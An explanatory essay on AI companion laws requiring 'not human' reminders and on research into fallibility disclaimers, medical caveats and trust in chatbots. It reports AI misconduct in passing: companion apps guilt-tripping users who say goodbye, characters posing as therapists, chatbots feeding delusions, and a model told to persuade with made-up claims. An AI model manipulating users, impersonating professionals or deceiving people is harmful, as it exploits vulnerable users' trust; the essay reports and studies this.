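Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, 40 attorneys general notified the court of their concerns, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that one condition they want for any sale is the removal of characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers. The company had instead relied on a notice to cancel out those characters' false claims.

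On 2 December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that an investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the platform. Faisal (2026) reported in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that the court hearing on the sale was set for 7 and 8 December. No ruling in the Pennsylvania case had been reported by then. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, but US law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so the suit need not end with the sale.

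### A dead man's statement in court

At Gabriel Horcasitas's sentencing in Arizona in May 2025, Chris Pelkey's family showed the judge a video of an AI likeness of Pelkey, whom Horcasitas had shot dead in a road-rage incident in 2021. The likeness introduced itself as an AI recreation, then told Horcasitas that in another life the two could have been friends, and spoke of forgiveness. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had written the words. She said they were what her brother would have wanted to say, but that she herself was not ready to forgive.

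The judge, Todd Lang, told the family that he "loved that AI" and that the forgiveness felt genuine to him. He sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than the prosecution had requested.

The judge's remarks show that he valued the video. They don't show that he forgot Pelkey's sister wrote it, because her idea of what her brother would have said is some evidence of what he was like, and the judge had heard about Pelkey's character from others that day.

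Lang's sentence is even weaker evidence of the video's effect. Lang had also heard the facts of the shooting and statements from people who knew Pelkey, and the family had asked for the maximum. A plea for forgiveness would more naturally lead to a shorter sentence than a longer one. Nobody knows what Lang would have decided without the video, because there was only one judge and one defendant, with no comparison case. To test the likeness's effect, researchers could give many judges the same case file, then show some of them the likeness and have others watch Wales read the same words in her own voice.

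## Reminders that an AI companion is not human

Companies design AI companions to remember a user and talk to her every day, whereas she may talk to an AI playing a pilot only once. By the time her relationship with a companion matters to her, months may have passed since she read the notice at sign-up. Several American states now require companies to repeat the notice.

### What the laws require

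New York's law came first, in November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires a company to tell people, in speech or writing, that they are "not communicating with a human". The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) limits the law to systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts customer service bots and tools sold mainly for research or technical help.

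California's law defines a companion by whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the companion was human. Washington's law will also require companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human or contradicting the notice, according to the Washington State Legislature's bill text. Oregon's companion law has its own disclosure rules and takes effect on the same day as Washington's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026).

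| | New York | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| First notice to adults | At the start, but no more than once a day | Only if they would otherwise be misled | At the start |
| Reminders to adults | Every three hours | None | Every three hours |
| Reminders to minors | Every three hours | Every three hours, with advice to take a break | Every hour |

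California's extra duties towards minors apply only when the company knows the user is a minor. Washington's also apply when the product is aimed at minors.

The New York State Assembly's earlier bill, *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), would have required the notice to also say that the companion is "unable to feel human emotion". The enacted section doesn't contain those words, although some summaries of the law include them. The omission matters because a user who knows that her companion is software may still believe that it cares about her.

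The European Commission expects AI companions to need reminders in addition to the single notice that Article 50 requires. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services. The rules would have companies show a pop-up reminder when a user seems excessively dependent, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

Many users would never see a reminder that appears after three hours of use. *Companion chatbots* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the California bill, cites an estimate that the average Character.AI user spends about two hours a day on the platform. At that rate, a user in New York would see the notice once a day.

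### What lawmakers wanted to change

A reminder might change what a user believes her companion is, how attached she becomes to it, how much time she spends with it, or how much it influences her opinions. A user could spend half as much time with her companion and still believe everything it tells her.

Lawmakers were mostly worried about attachment. New York Assembly member Alex Bores said in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025) that users know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human anyway, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". The California committee likewise wrote that its bill was about emotional entanglement and "not just deception".

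At that stage, the Californian bill would have required companies to remind every user every three hours that the AI companion is not human. It would also have required them to take reasonable steps against tricks such as rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, which can keep people hooked. The legislature dropped both provisions. For adults, the remaining notice deals only with deception.

California's advice to minors to take a break addresses how long they spend with the chatbot. None of the three states' reminder provisions mentions persuasion, and persuasion hardly came up in the debate. One exception is a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), in which a campaign group warned that immersive conversations make it hard to judge a chatbot's information objectively.

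### The ELIZA effect

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described a program called ELIZA that matched patterns in what people typed and returned scripted replies, often in the manner of a psychotherapist. He later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so she could talk to it alone. People's tendency to attribute understanding and feelings to a program, even when they know it is a program, became known as the ELIZA effect.

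The ELIZA effect doesn't depend on mistaking a companion for a person, so users can become attached even when they have no such mistake for a reminder to correct. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) summarizes attachment theory as saying that people become attached to a partner who seems safe and reliable. A companion is available at any hour, and users don't have to worry about annoying it. The fact that it isn't human contradicts none of this and may even help explain it.

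A more detailed reminder would give users more to reconsider. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, point to a North Carolina bill that would require companies to explain that a companion is a statistical model without feelings such as love. An attached user may believe the companion has such feelings, and this explanation would address that belief. But it would also commit the state to a position on machine feelings, while AI scientists still disagree about whether an AI could ever be conscious.

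### Could reminders make things worse?

In a February 2026 commentary in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue that the new reminders may be useless or harmful. They draw on other people's studies and their own earlier work, and the commentary does not report a trial of reminders.

Laestadius and colleagues start from the claim that users already know their companion is an AI. Laestadius told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real*, that their earlier study of the companion app Replika found users forming long friendships and romances while fully aware that it was an AI. This is very likely true of most adults. Nearly everyone in the British trial of a political chatbot also knew they were talking to an AI. But accounts from users who know this can't establish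 how many others don't. The Californian committee describes a Belgian man who reportedly came to believe that his chatbot was a real person, and who later took his own life.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo then argue that people find it easier to confide in a companion when they know it isn't human, because they expect that software won't judge them, tease them or tell everyone at school. Confiding tends to deepen attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the bond it is meant to weaken, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

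Frei and Sparzynski report that people, especially socially anxious ones, may trust a system more and tell it more about themselves when they know that it is artificial. The review *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* similarly notes that human-like features sometimes make people disclose less to counselling chatbots. These findings give much weaker support to the idea that reminders make people confide more. If users already know that the system is artificial, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide. It could matter only by bringing the fact back to mind at the right moment, and whether it does so is a separate question.

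The researchers' most serious worry is that reminders could cause distress. Some users draw comfort from a companion and are sad that it isn't human, so a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone. In the worst case, the researchers fear, someone told that the companion can't be reached in this reality might attempt suicide to join it. They cite a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot.

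Such cases justify caution, but they can't show that a reminder contributed to anyone's death. Laestadius also told Kokal about Replika users who felt suicidal after their companion behaved erratically. But a sudden change in a companion's personality is different from a notice from the company that doesn't change the personality. The risk from reminders seems real, but its size is unknown.

Reminders on a timer would sometimes reach people during a crisis. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* describes an analysis of 3,200 mental health conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot, 37% of which contained messages about a crisis such as suicidal thoughts. The share across all conversations must be far lower, since these were all about mental health.

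Specialists disagree about what to do in such conversations. Laestadius wants research into when companies should pause reminders, and expects them to do less harm when the conversation is less intense. Frei and Sparzynski suggest considering periodic reminders only in emotional or intimate conversations, which is almost the reverse. China's draft also singled out dependent users. However, the people a reminder could help most may also be the ones it could hurt most.

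Laestadius objects to interrupting people with reminders when they haven't asked. She would still ban companies from letting a chatbot lie about what it is, which is close to what Washington's law does.

### Children and people losing touch with reality

Reminders could be worth having even if they do nothing for most users, as long as they help the few who are confused and don't harm the rest. Young children are the clearest case. ConnectSafely's *AI Isn't Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is* cites a 2026 assessment of AI toys by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which found that young children "cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people".

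The reminder gives new information to a child who doesn't know that her AI companion isn't human. It is less certain that she can use it, because advertising labels barely helped minors recognize advertising, and a written notice doesn't help a child who can't read. A parent in the room might benefit more than she does.

The other group is people who are losing touch with reality. Dohnány and colleagues, writing in *Nature Mental Health*, propose that a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases can reinforce each other, strengthening false beliefs as the user grows closer to the chatbot and withdraws from other people. Reminders are worth having for these users because they come from outside that loop.

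A reminder that the chatbot is not human may still not address the problem. The Californian committee mentions reports of chatbots suggesting that users were divine or that the FBI was watching them. A man who believes the FBI is watching him can accept that a machine told him so and still believe it. He might even trust the machine more because he thinks it has no reason to lie. A notice about the false belief would be more relevant to him, though a person with a delusion may well reject both notices.

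### Three weeks with Replika

A few experiments on AI companions bear indirectly on reminders. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. They checked compliance with time-stamped screenshots, and 155 participants finished.

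The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported wanting company and support more than the word-game group did after one week (1.95 versus 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks, but the gap had disappeared by the end.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reported that, after four weeks, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against the idea that companions hook everyone who tries them. It is weaker evidence about people who seek one out, because these participants took part for pay. Those who kept to the minimum also used Replika for little more than three hours in total, about as long as New York allows between reminders. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate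 effect.

Guingrich and Graziano were particularly interested in anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities such as consciousness or feelings to something that isn't human. People who began the study wanting more company tended to anthropomorphize Replika more (a correlation of 0.40), though lonelier people did not. Those who anthropomorphized Replika more also tended to report that it had a larger effect on their relationships with other people (a correlation of 0.52). The researchers conclude that seeing the chatbot as human-like is part of how it affects a user's social life.

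If they are right, a reminder that reduced anthropomorphism would also reduce those effects. But the people who anthropomorphized Replika most described its effects as more positive, so it isn't obvious that a reminder would help them. Scores on a separate measure of social health showed no relationship with anthropomorphism.

The evidence for causation is also weaker than it looks, because people weren't randomly assigned to see Replika as human-like. Some participants attributed mental states to the word games, and they reported larger social effects from the games. In the study's statistical model, the link between anthropomorphism and reported effects was about equally strong for Replika (0.30) and the games (0.31). Some people may simply give higher answers to both kinds of question.

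### Describing a companion as a mind or a machine

To test whether anthropomorphism matters, researchers have to vary it. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited people at fairs, shopping venues and a museum for a 15-minute chat with a Replika companion named Jackie. Before the chat, some read that Jackie had a warm personality based on "deep mind and emotion", while others read that it simulated social functions "without any mind or emotion behind it".

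This is close to the sentence that New York left out of its law. It had a limited effect. People who had read about Jackie's mind were somewhat less sceptical about feeling in step with such a companion, but no more inclined to think that talking to it could be meaningful or make them better people. Most participants doubted that Jackie had feelings anyway. After the chat, participants across both groups rated its capacity for feelings at 2.29 out of 7 on average.

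Banks and Li had no group that read a neutral description, so they can't tell whether saying the AI has a mind raised the ratings or denying it lowered them. Participants also read only one description, before their first meeting with the AI. A reminder in the third month of a relationship has to counter many more impressions the user has already formed.

A larger study helps with the missing comparison. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch either no video or a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated the extent to which language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

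The companion video raised these ratings. The machine and tool videos changed how people felt about language models but not how much of a mind they attributed to them. Raising the ratings was easier than lowering them, probably because they were low to begin with. The companion video raised them again nine months later, in a study with 604 people.

Reminders that a companion is a machine also have to counter its maker's advertising. *Beyond humanism* notes that Replika's website calls it "The AI companion who cares". If Chen and colleagues' result applies to advertising, the slogan may do more to make users believe the companion has a mind than a notice can do to remove that belief. A law could restrict such slogans instead of requiring notices.

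The second study also contains the best hint that such messages could affect persuasion. People who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on a model's answers when the answers contradicted themselves. Explaining how the system works may therefore make people more alert to bad answers without changing their view of its mind. A one-line reminder in a companion app would probably have less effect, because the people in the study had watched several minutes of explanation and were looking up facts, not talking to a companion they had known for months.

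### What happens at goodbye

A reminder is supposed to give the user a chance to stop, but some companions try to keep the user from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond when someone says goodbye. In 1,200 conversations, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The companions replied with an emotional tactic 37% of the time, such as trying to make the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss.

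In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased people's activity in the chat after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. The starting point was presumably low, since people who say goodbye normally leave. They stayed because they were curious or because the message annoyed them, not because they were enjoying themselves. The tactics also made people more inclined to give up the app.

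Reminders are badly suited to this problem. In one of the researchers' examples, a companion mentions a selfie it took today and asks whether the user wants to see it. The user can know that software takes no selfies and still be curious, much as television viewers are curious about a cliffhanger in a show they know is fiction. The timing is also wrong. A three-hour reminder won't reach a user who says goodbye after 40 minutes, even if the companion talks her into staying another 20.

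Rules about a companion's behaviour can directly govern what it does when a user tries to leave. Washington will bar companions from using manipulative techniques with minors, including excessive praise and prompts to return for more support, according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026). Adults there will be reminded that the companion is not human but won't have this protection.

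### Does attachment make people easier to persuade?

The farewell experiments show that a companion's words can change what people do for a few minutes, but none of the experiments on companions show that attached users adopt the companion's opinions.

She might follow the companion's advice because it has listened to her for months and earned some trust, deserved or not. Sah and colleagues found that when human advisers disclose a personal interest, people can also feel pressure to follow their advice because refusing would look like an accusation. That pressure could be stronger with an AI companion she sees as a friend.

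Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues have come closest to testing the relationship itself. In randomized trials with 3,532 people, they adjusted how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people using relationship-seeking versions showed growing signs of attachment even as they enjoyed the chatbot less, and they came to see it as more like a friend than a tool. A company can therefore design a chatbot to create attachment. These results don't show whether that attachment makes people easier to persuade about other matters.

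Eight weeks of covert political persuasion by an ordinary chatbot barely changed American voters' views, mostly because politics seldom came up. People would also seldom discuss tax policy with a companion, but they do bring it personal questions, such as whether a partner is treating them badly or whether to keep taking a medicine. If attachment increases persuasion on any subject, researchers should look for the effect in beliefs about these personal questions.

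Suppose a user has talked to an AI companion called Captain Reyes every evening for a year. The captain remembers her worries and has been right about many small things. When it tells her that night flights are dangerous, she believes it because of that record, and a notice that the captain isn't human doesn't change the record. The notice would help only if she believes the captain partly because, by late evening, she has stopped thinking about what she is talking to. Bores's case for reminders depends on enough people forgetting in this way, while Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's doubts depend on people trusting a companion because of its record.

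### A trial of the reminders themselves

No published trial appears to have compared companion users given recurring reminders with users given none. In *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo said there is no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments. Nor has anyone measured whether reminders change how long people use companions or how much companions persuade them, how often reminders cause distress, or whether users still read them after seeing them many times.

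Such a trial would be hard to run from a university, because the people it most needs to study are in emotional crisis and an ethics board would hesitate to let researchers experiment on them. Laestadius told Kokal that the companies already have the relevant data, and that ideally they would share it with researchers and commit to publishing the results, whatever they were.

Laws in New York and Washington set a minimum frequency for reminders, so a company could randomly assign some adults to get them every hour and others every three hours without breaking either law. It could also compare "not human" with a fuller statement that the companion has no feelings, and timed reminders with ones shown during a lull in the conversation. Researchers would have to watch for distress throughout and be ready to stop the experiment.

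Usage logs would show how much time people spend with a companion, and surveys could track their attachment to it. To measure persuasion, researchers would also need to have companions make claims already known to be true or false, then ask users about those claims weeks later. This part is the easiest to leave out because no law requires it.

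## Warnings attached to a model's answers

A reminder that an AI companion isn't human doesn't tell users whether its answers are correct. Fallibility notices warn users that answers may be wrong, and they take three forms. A standing line, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes", stays under the chat box whatever the user asks. A caveat is part of an answer, such as a closing sentence saying that the model isn't a doctor or advising the user to see one. A signal of doubt marks a single claim, such as a highlight on a dose that the model generated with low confidence.

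### Ten answers, two of them wrong

Suppose a user asks a chatbot ten questions about a new medicine and two of the answers are wrong. The same notice appears under all ten, so reading it doesn't change the 2 in 10 chance that any given answer is wrong. If the notice makes her cautious and she acts on only five answers, chosen at random, she can expect to act on one wrong answer instead of two, but also on four right answers instead of eight.

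Suppose a model gives a user ten answers, two of them wrong, and she has time to check three. If she picks three at random, she will miss both errors 47% of the time and catch both only 7% of the time. But if the interface marks three answers as doubtful, including both wrong ones, she can check those three and catch both errors.

Bayes' rule gives the general reason. For any sign that can accompany an answer,

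$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{sign})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{sign})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{right})}$$

A notice that appears under every answer leaves the odds that an answer is wrong at 2 to 8. The doubt marks appear on both wrong answers and on one of the eight right ones, so a wrong answer is eight times as likely as a right one to be marked. The odds that a marked answer is wrong are therefore 2 to 1.

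A standing disclaimer can still prompt her to check the answers where an error would do the most harm, such as one about the maximum dose, but she has to work out for herself which answers those are.

### How often models add medical caveats

Researchers find medical caveats in almost none of models' answers or in almost all of them, depending on what they count. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and early 2025. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 0.97% for 2025, although the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

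Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which is far more common. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 questions from real patients to four popular models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised consulting a professional.

*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), the most recent count, covers mental health and draws on 35,055 answers from 41 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated judge found that 85% of the answers advised consulting a professional and 11% said the model was not qualified. The first figure may be too high, because in a sample that people also coded, the judge found such advice in 85% of answers and the human coders in 74%. Models varied widely in how often they said they were not qualified. Qwen 3.5 Plus did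 so in 91% of its answers, but 21 models did so in fewer than 2%. There was no clear trend across generations, so the decline that Sharma and colleagues reported has not continued everywhere.

How often a model adds a disclaimer also depends on the task. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, GPT-4o attached disclaimers to 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays, while Sharma and colleagues found rates as low as 1% to 2% for late-2024 OpenAI models reading chest X-rays and skin photographs. *Evaluation of ChatGPT's reliability in answering questions about short stature* reports that updated versions of ChatGPT answered questions about growth better but recommended professional care much less often.

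These caveats vary mostly with the person asking and the symptoms. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, models advised consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and relatives, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians. GPT-5.6 Sol gave this advice to practically every patient, so for patients it was effectively a fixed disclaimer. The models that Reis and colleagues tested gave stronger advice for more urgent symptoms, and more often told people to seek help immediately.

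Warnings that get stronger as a situation gets more urgent are useful, but they depend on the same judgment as the rest of the answer. If a model mistakes a dangerous headache for eye strain, it will probably also give too weak a warning to a user who urgently needs to go to a hospital.

### Medical students and ambiguous cases

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested ChatGPT's standing warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three cases made ambiguous by mixing signs of two illnesses. The students then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. Students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, and those who did not see it changed 15.3%.

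The title overstates the result. The 95% interval on the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. Given that 15.3% of diagnoses changed without the warning, this interval is consistent with anywhere from about 8% to about 32% changing with it. The warning could therefore have halved ChatGPT's influence or doubled it.

Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that the warning couldn't lower their trust further. On average, the students moved 15% of the way from their own answer to the advice, half the average in earlier research on advice-taking. Both diagnoses fitted every case, so the experiment can't show whether the students were wise to give the advice so little weight.

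Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 members of the public, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, to judge 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about problems such as chest pain, rashes and a child's fever. The researchers had classified ten of the chatbot's answers as accurate and five as inaccurate. Participants trusted the inaccurate answers about 2 points less on a seven-point scale, but 11% to 36% of them, depending on the answer, still judged an inaccurate answer to be accurate. They generally thought the chatbot sounded confident, whether its wording was firm or tentative.

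The share of participants who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across answers with a disclaimer, and from 41% to 89% across answers without one. Denecke and Gabarron call the effect of disclaimers mixed, but their design could hardly have isolated that effect. The wording of the disclaimers varied, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order. Six of the seven disclaimers were attached to accurate answers, while four of the five inaccurate answers had none. People who wanted a second opinion on an answer without a disclaimer may simply have noticed that the answer was bad.

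### Logic questions and jars of beans

Researchers need to count good and bad advice separately to find out whether a warning helps people choose between them. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) did this with 400 Americans and advice from GPT-4o. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated how many beans were in two photographed jars. They answered alone, read the model's advice, then answered again. The advice on the logic questions was right half the time.

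One group read the advice as the model wrote it. A second group read the advice with a reminder at the end to verify the information because the model might not know the user's full circumstances. A third saw pink or red highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth read reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it.

The table shows how often participants followed advice that disagreed with their first answer. For the jars, participants followed the advice if they moved more than halfway to the model's number, and the advice was good if that number was closer to the truth than their own.

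| Form of the advice | Followed good advice, logic | Followed bad advice, logic | Followed good advice, jars | Followed bad advice, jars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

All three changes reduced how often people followed bad advice, though not every reduction was statistically significant. On the logic questions, highlighting the doubtful words or withholding the answer also seemed to make people less likely to follow good advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad, and only on the logic questions, where the ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62.

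The unchanging warning doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, but it may have had this effect by making people examine the reasoning. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check an answer, whereas people can't check a bean count when some beans are hidden behind others. If this is right, an unchanging warning helps when readers can check an answer themselves, but people often consult a chatbot because they can't.

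The result could also be due to chance, because the p-value was 0.04 and the researchers made a dozen such comparisons across the three changes, the two tasks and several definitions of following. The disclaimer did not significantly change how many questions people finally got right. Participants saw it only a few times, and Bo and colleagues warn that regular users may develop alarm fatigue, learning to ignore a warning that is usually unnecessary.

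People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had judged the advice correctly. In all four groups, confidence on the logic questions rose more when people had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they had made the right choice.

### Health warnings that lower trust

A fuller warning might help people judge when to rely on a model. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared the usual standing disclaimer with a set of cards about the risks of using language models for health information. Each card named a risk, gave an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the model's reply. The set came in four versions, covering either general or health-specific risks, with or without an explanation of how language models produce such errors.

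The 500 American participants then viewed the same five conversations about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. The comparison group saw no cards, only the notice "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the chat.

Trust in AI for health information averaged 2.73 on a five-point scale among those who saw cards and 3.13 in the comparison group, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones. Explaining how the errors arise made no significant difference.

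The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a model. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, not a significant difference. Many participants wrote that they would be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. One wrote that the unreliability seemed to make the system "useless or require a structured way of using it".

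Zhou and colleagues predicted that good risk information would raise people's confidence about when to rely on language models. Confidence rose only among participants who already knew more about AI, and it fell among those who don't enjoy thinking hard about problems. Higher confidence isn't always an improvement, however. In the comparison group, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most and were surest about when to rely on them. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people.

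The effect also depended on what people wanted from the model. The cards made them less comfortable using it, relative to a search engine, for medical questions and for help living with a condition. The cards made no detectable difference for emotional companionship, the only use for which people in every group preferred the model to a search engine. That preference makes sense because a list of web pages offers little companionship. Warnings about false medical facts also give someone who is lonely little reason to stop chatting with the model.

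Every group saw a warning of some kind, so the experiment can't show whether the standing line had any effect. It also doesn't show whether people made better decisions, because the researchers measured trust and confidence but not reliance. It's unclear whether an average trust of 2.73 is closer than 3.13 to the level of trust the models warrant.

### An assistant that was always wrong

People might learn from experience which model to rely on, even if warnings don't teach them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers controlled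 whether the model argued for the right or wrong answer.

In the third experiment, with 420 students, the model was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them. In the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the student had got right with high confidence (95% on average). Only some students were told the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows what share of the students who talked with the model gave up their correct answer after the fifth conversation.

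| | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers shown after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| No answers shown | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied on the model according to its record. Without it, a model that had always been wrong persuaded about as many people as one that had always been right (38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant). The first two experiments showed the same pattern for questions people were unsure about. With feedback, the reliable model persuaded 95% of participants in the last conversation and the unreliable one persuaded 61%. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

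In all the experiments, the instructions stated that "The advisor may not always be correct" and asked participants to think critically. Because everyone received this disclaimer, its effect is unknown, and persuasion might have been even higher without it. The disclaimer did not enable people to tell a reliable assistant from an unreliable one, but the correct answers did, because they showed whether the model had been right.

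Feedback also made people rely more on the model with the good record, which a warning cannot do. But the last piece of advice was false in both cases, and 67% of the students who had good reason to trust the model followed it. A user of a chatbot that is nearly always right runs the same risk. A notice that even a reliable source can be wrong might be most useful to such a user, if she still reads it.

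Even people who recognize that a model is often wrong can be persuaded by it. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, participants rated the unreliable model as making more mistakes than the reliable one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet it persuaded just as many of them. People similarly follow human advisers they have reason to distrust.

The setting was extreme. The first experiment used GPT-4.5, instructed to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to make things up, and the participants in the first three experiments were psychology students. Everyday chatbots are seldom wrong five times in a row. Conversation itself also mattered. In the third experiment, 42% of students gave up their correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a one-line message that only stated the wrong answer. Bo and colleagues, Kıyak and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues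 all tested warnings alongside fixed text, so a warning may have more to overcome when the model can reply.

### Signals of doubt about one claim

Users rarely learn the correct answer right after a conversation, but a good signal that an answer is doubtful could partly make up for this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice a model's errors. It distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it, since a person can do any one of these without the others. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it compared. More targeted information looked better, though few studies have tested it. In one study, descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people detect errors and rely on the system appropriately in three kinds of task.

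Sources also helped, because a link makes an answer easier to check. Explanations without sources could do harm by making people rely more on both right and wrong answers. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without giving the reader a way to check it.

In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting doubtful words did not significantly improve people's choices. The colours reflected how probable the model had rated each word, not how likely the claim was to be true. A model can give a word in a true claim a low probability because the fact could be phrased another way, and it can give every word of a false claim a high one. A signal of doubt can work only if it appears more often on wrong claims than on right ones and readers understand it.

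### The cost of doubting correct answers

The more accurate a model is, the more a general warning costs, because most of the answers it makes people doubt are right. The jar experiment gives a rough idea of how much. The disclaimer reduced how often people followed good advice by 6 percentage points and bad advice by 8. (Neither drop was statistically significant, so this is only an illustration.)

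Suppose a user disagrees with a chatbot on 100 questions and the chatbot is right on 80 of them. With the disclaimer, she follows about five fewer right answers and about two fewer wrong ones, so the disclaimer is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as following a right one does good. If the chatbot is right on 95, she follows about six fewer right answers and avoids less than half a wrong answer on average, so the harm would have to be about 14 times the good.

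A chatbot that wrongly dismisses chest pain can cause a death, which is far worse than the afternoon a user loses to an unnecessary hospital trip. Few errors about recipes or films could do as much harm. A notice that appears under every answer has the same wording for all these topics, although the case for caution is far stronger for chest pain.

A warning does less harm if the user checks an answer instead of rejecting it, because checking confirms a correct answer. The harm also depends on where she looks instead, since she is worse off if she gives up a chatbot's correct answer for a worse one on a forum. The cards used by Zhou and colleagues shifted people's preferences on medical questions towards search engines, which lead to medical agencies but also to Reddit and YouTube.

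Companies bear little of this burden, and a standing disclaimer is among the cheapest measures they can take. But it may not protect them much legally. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.
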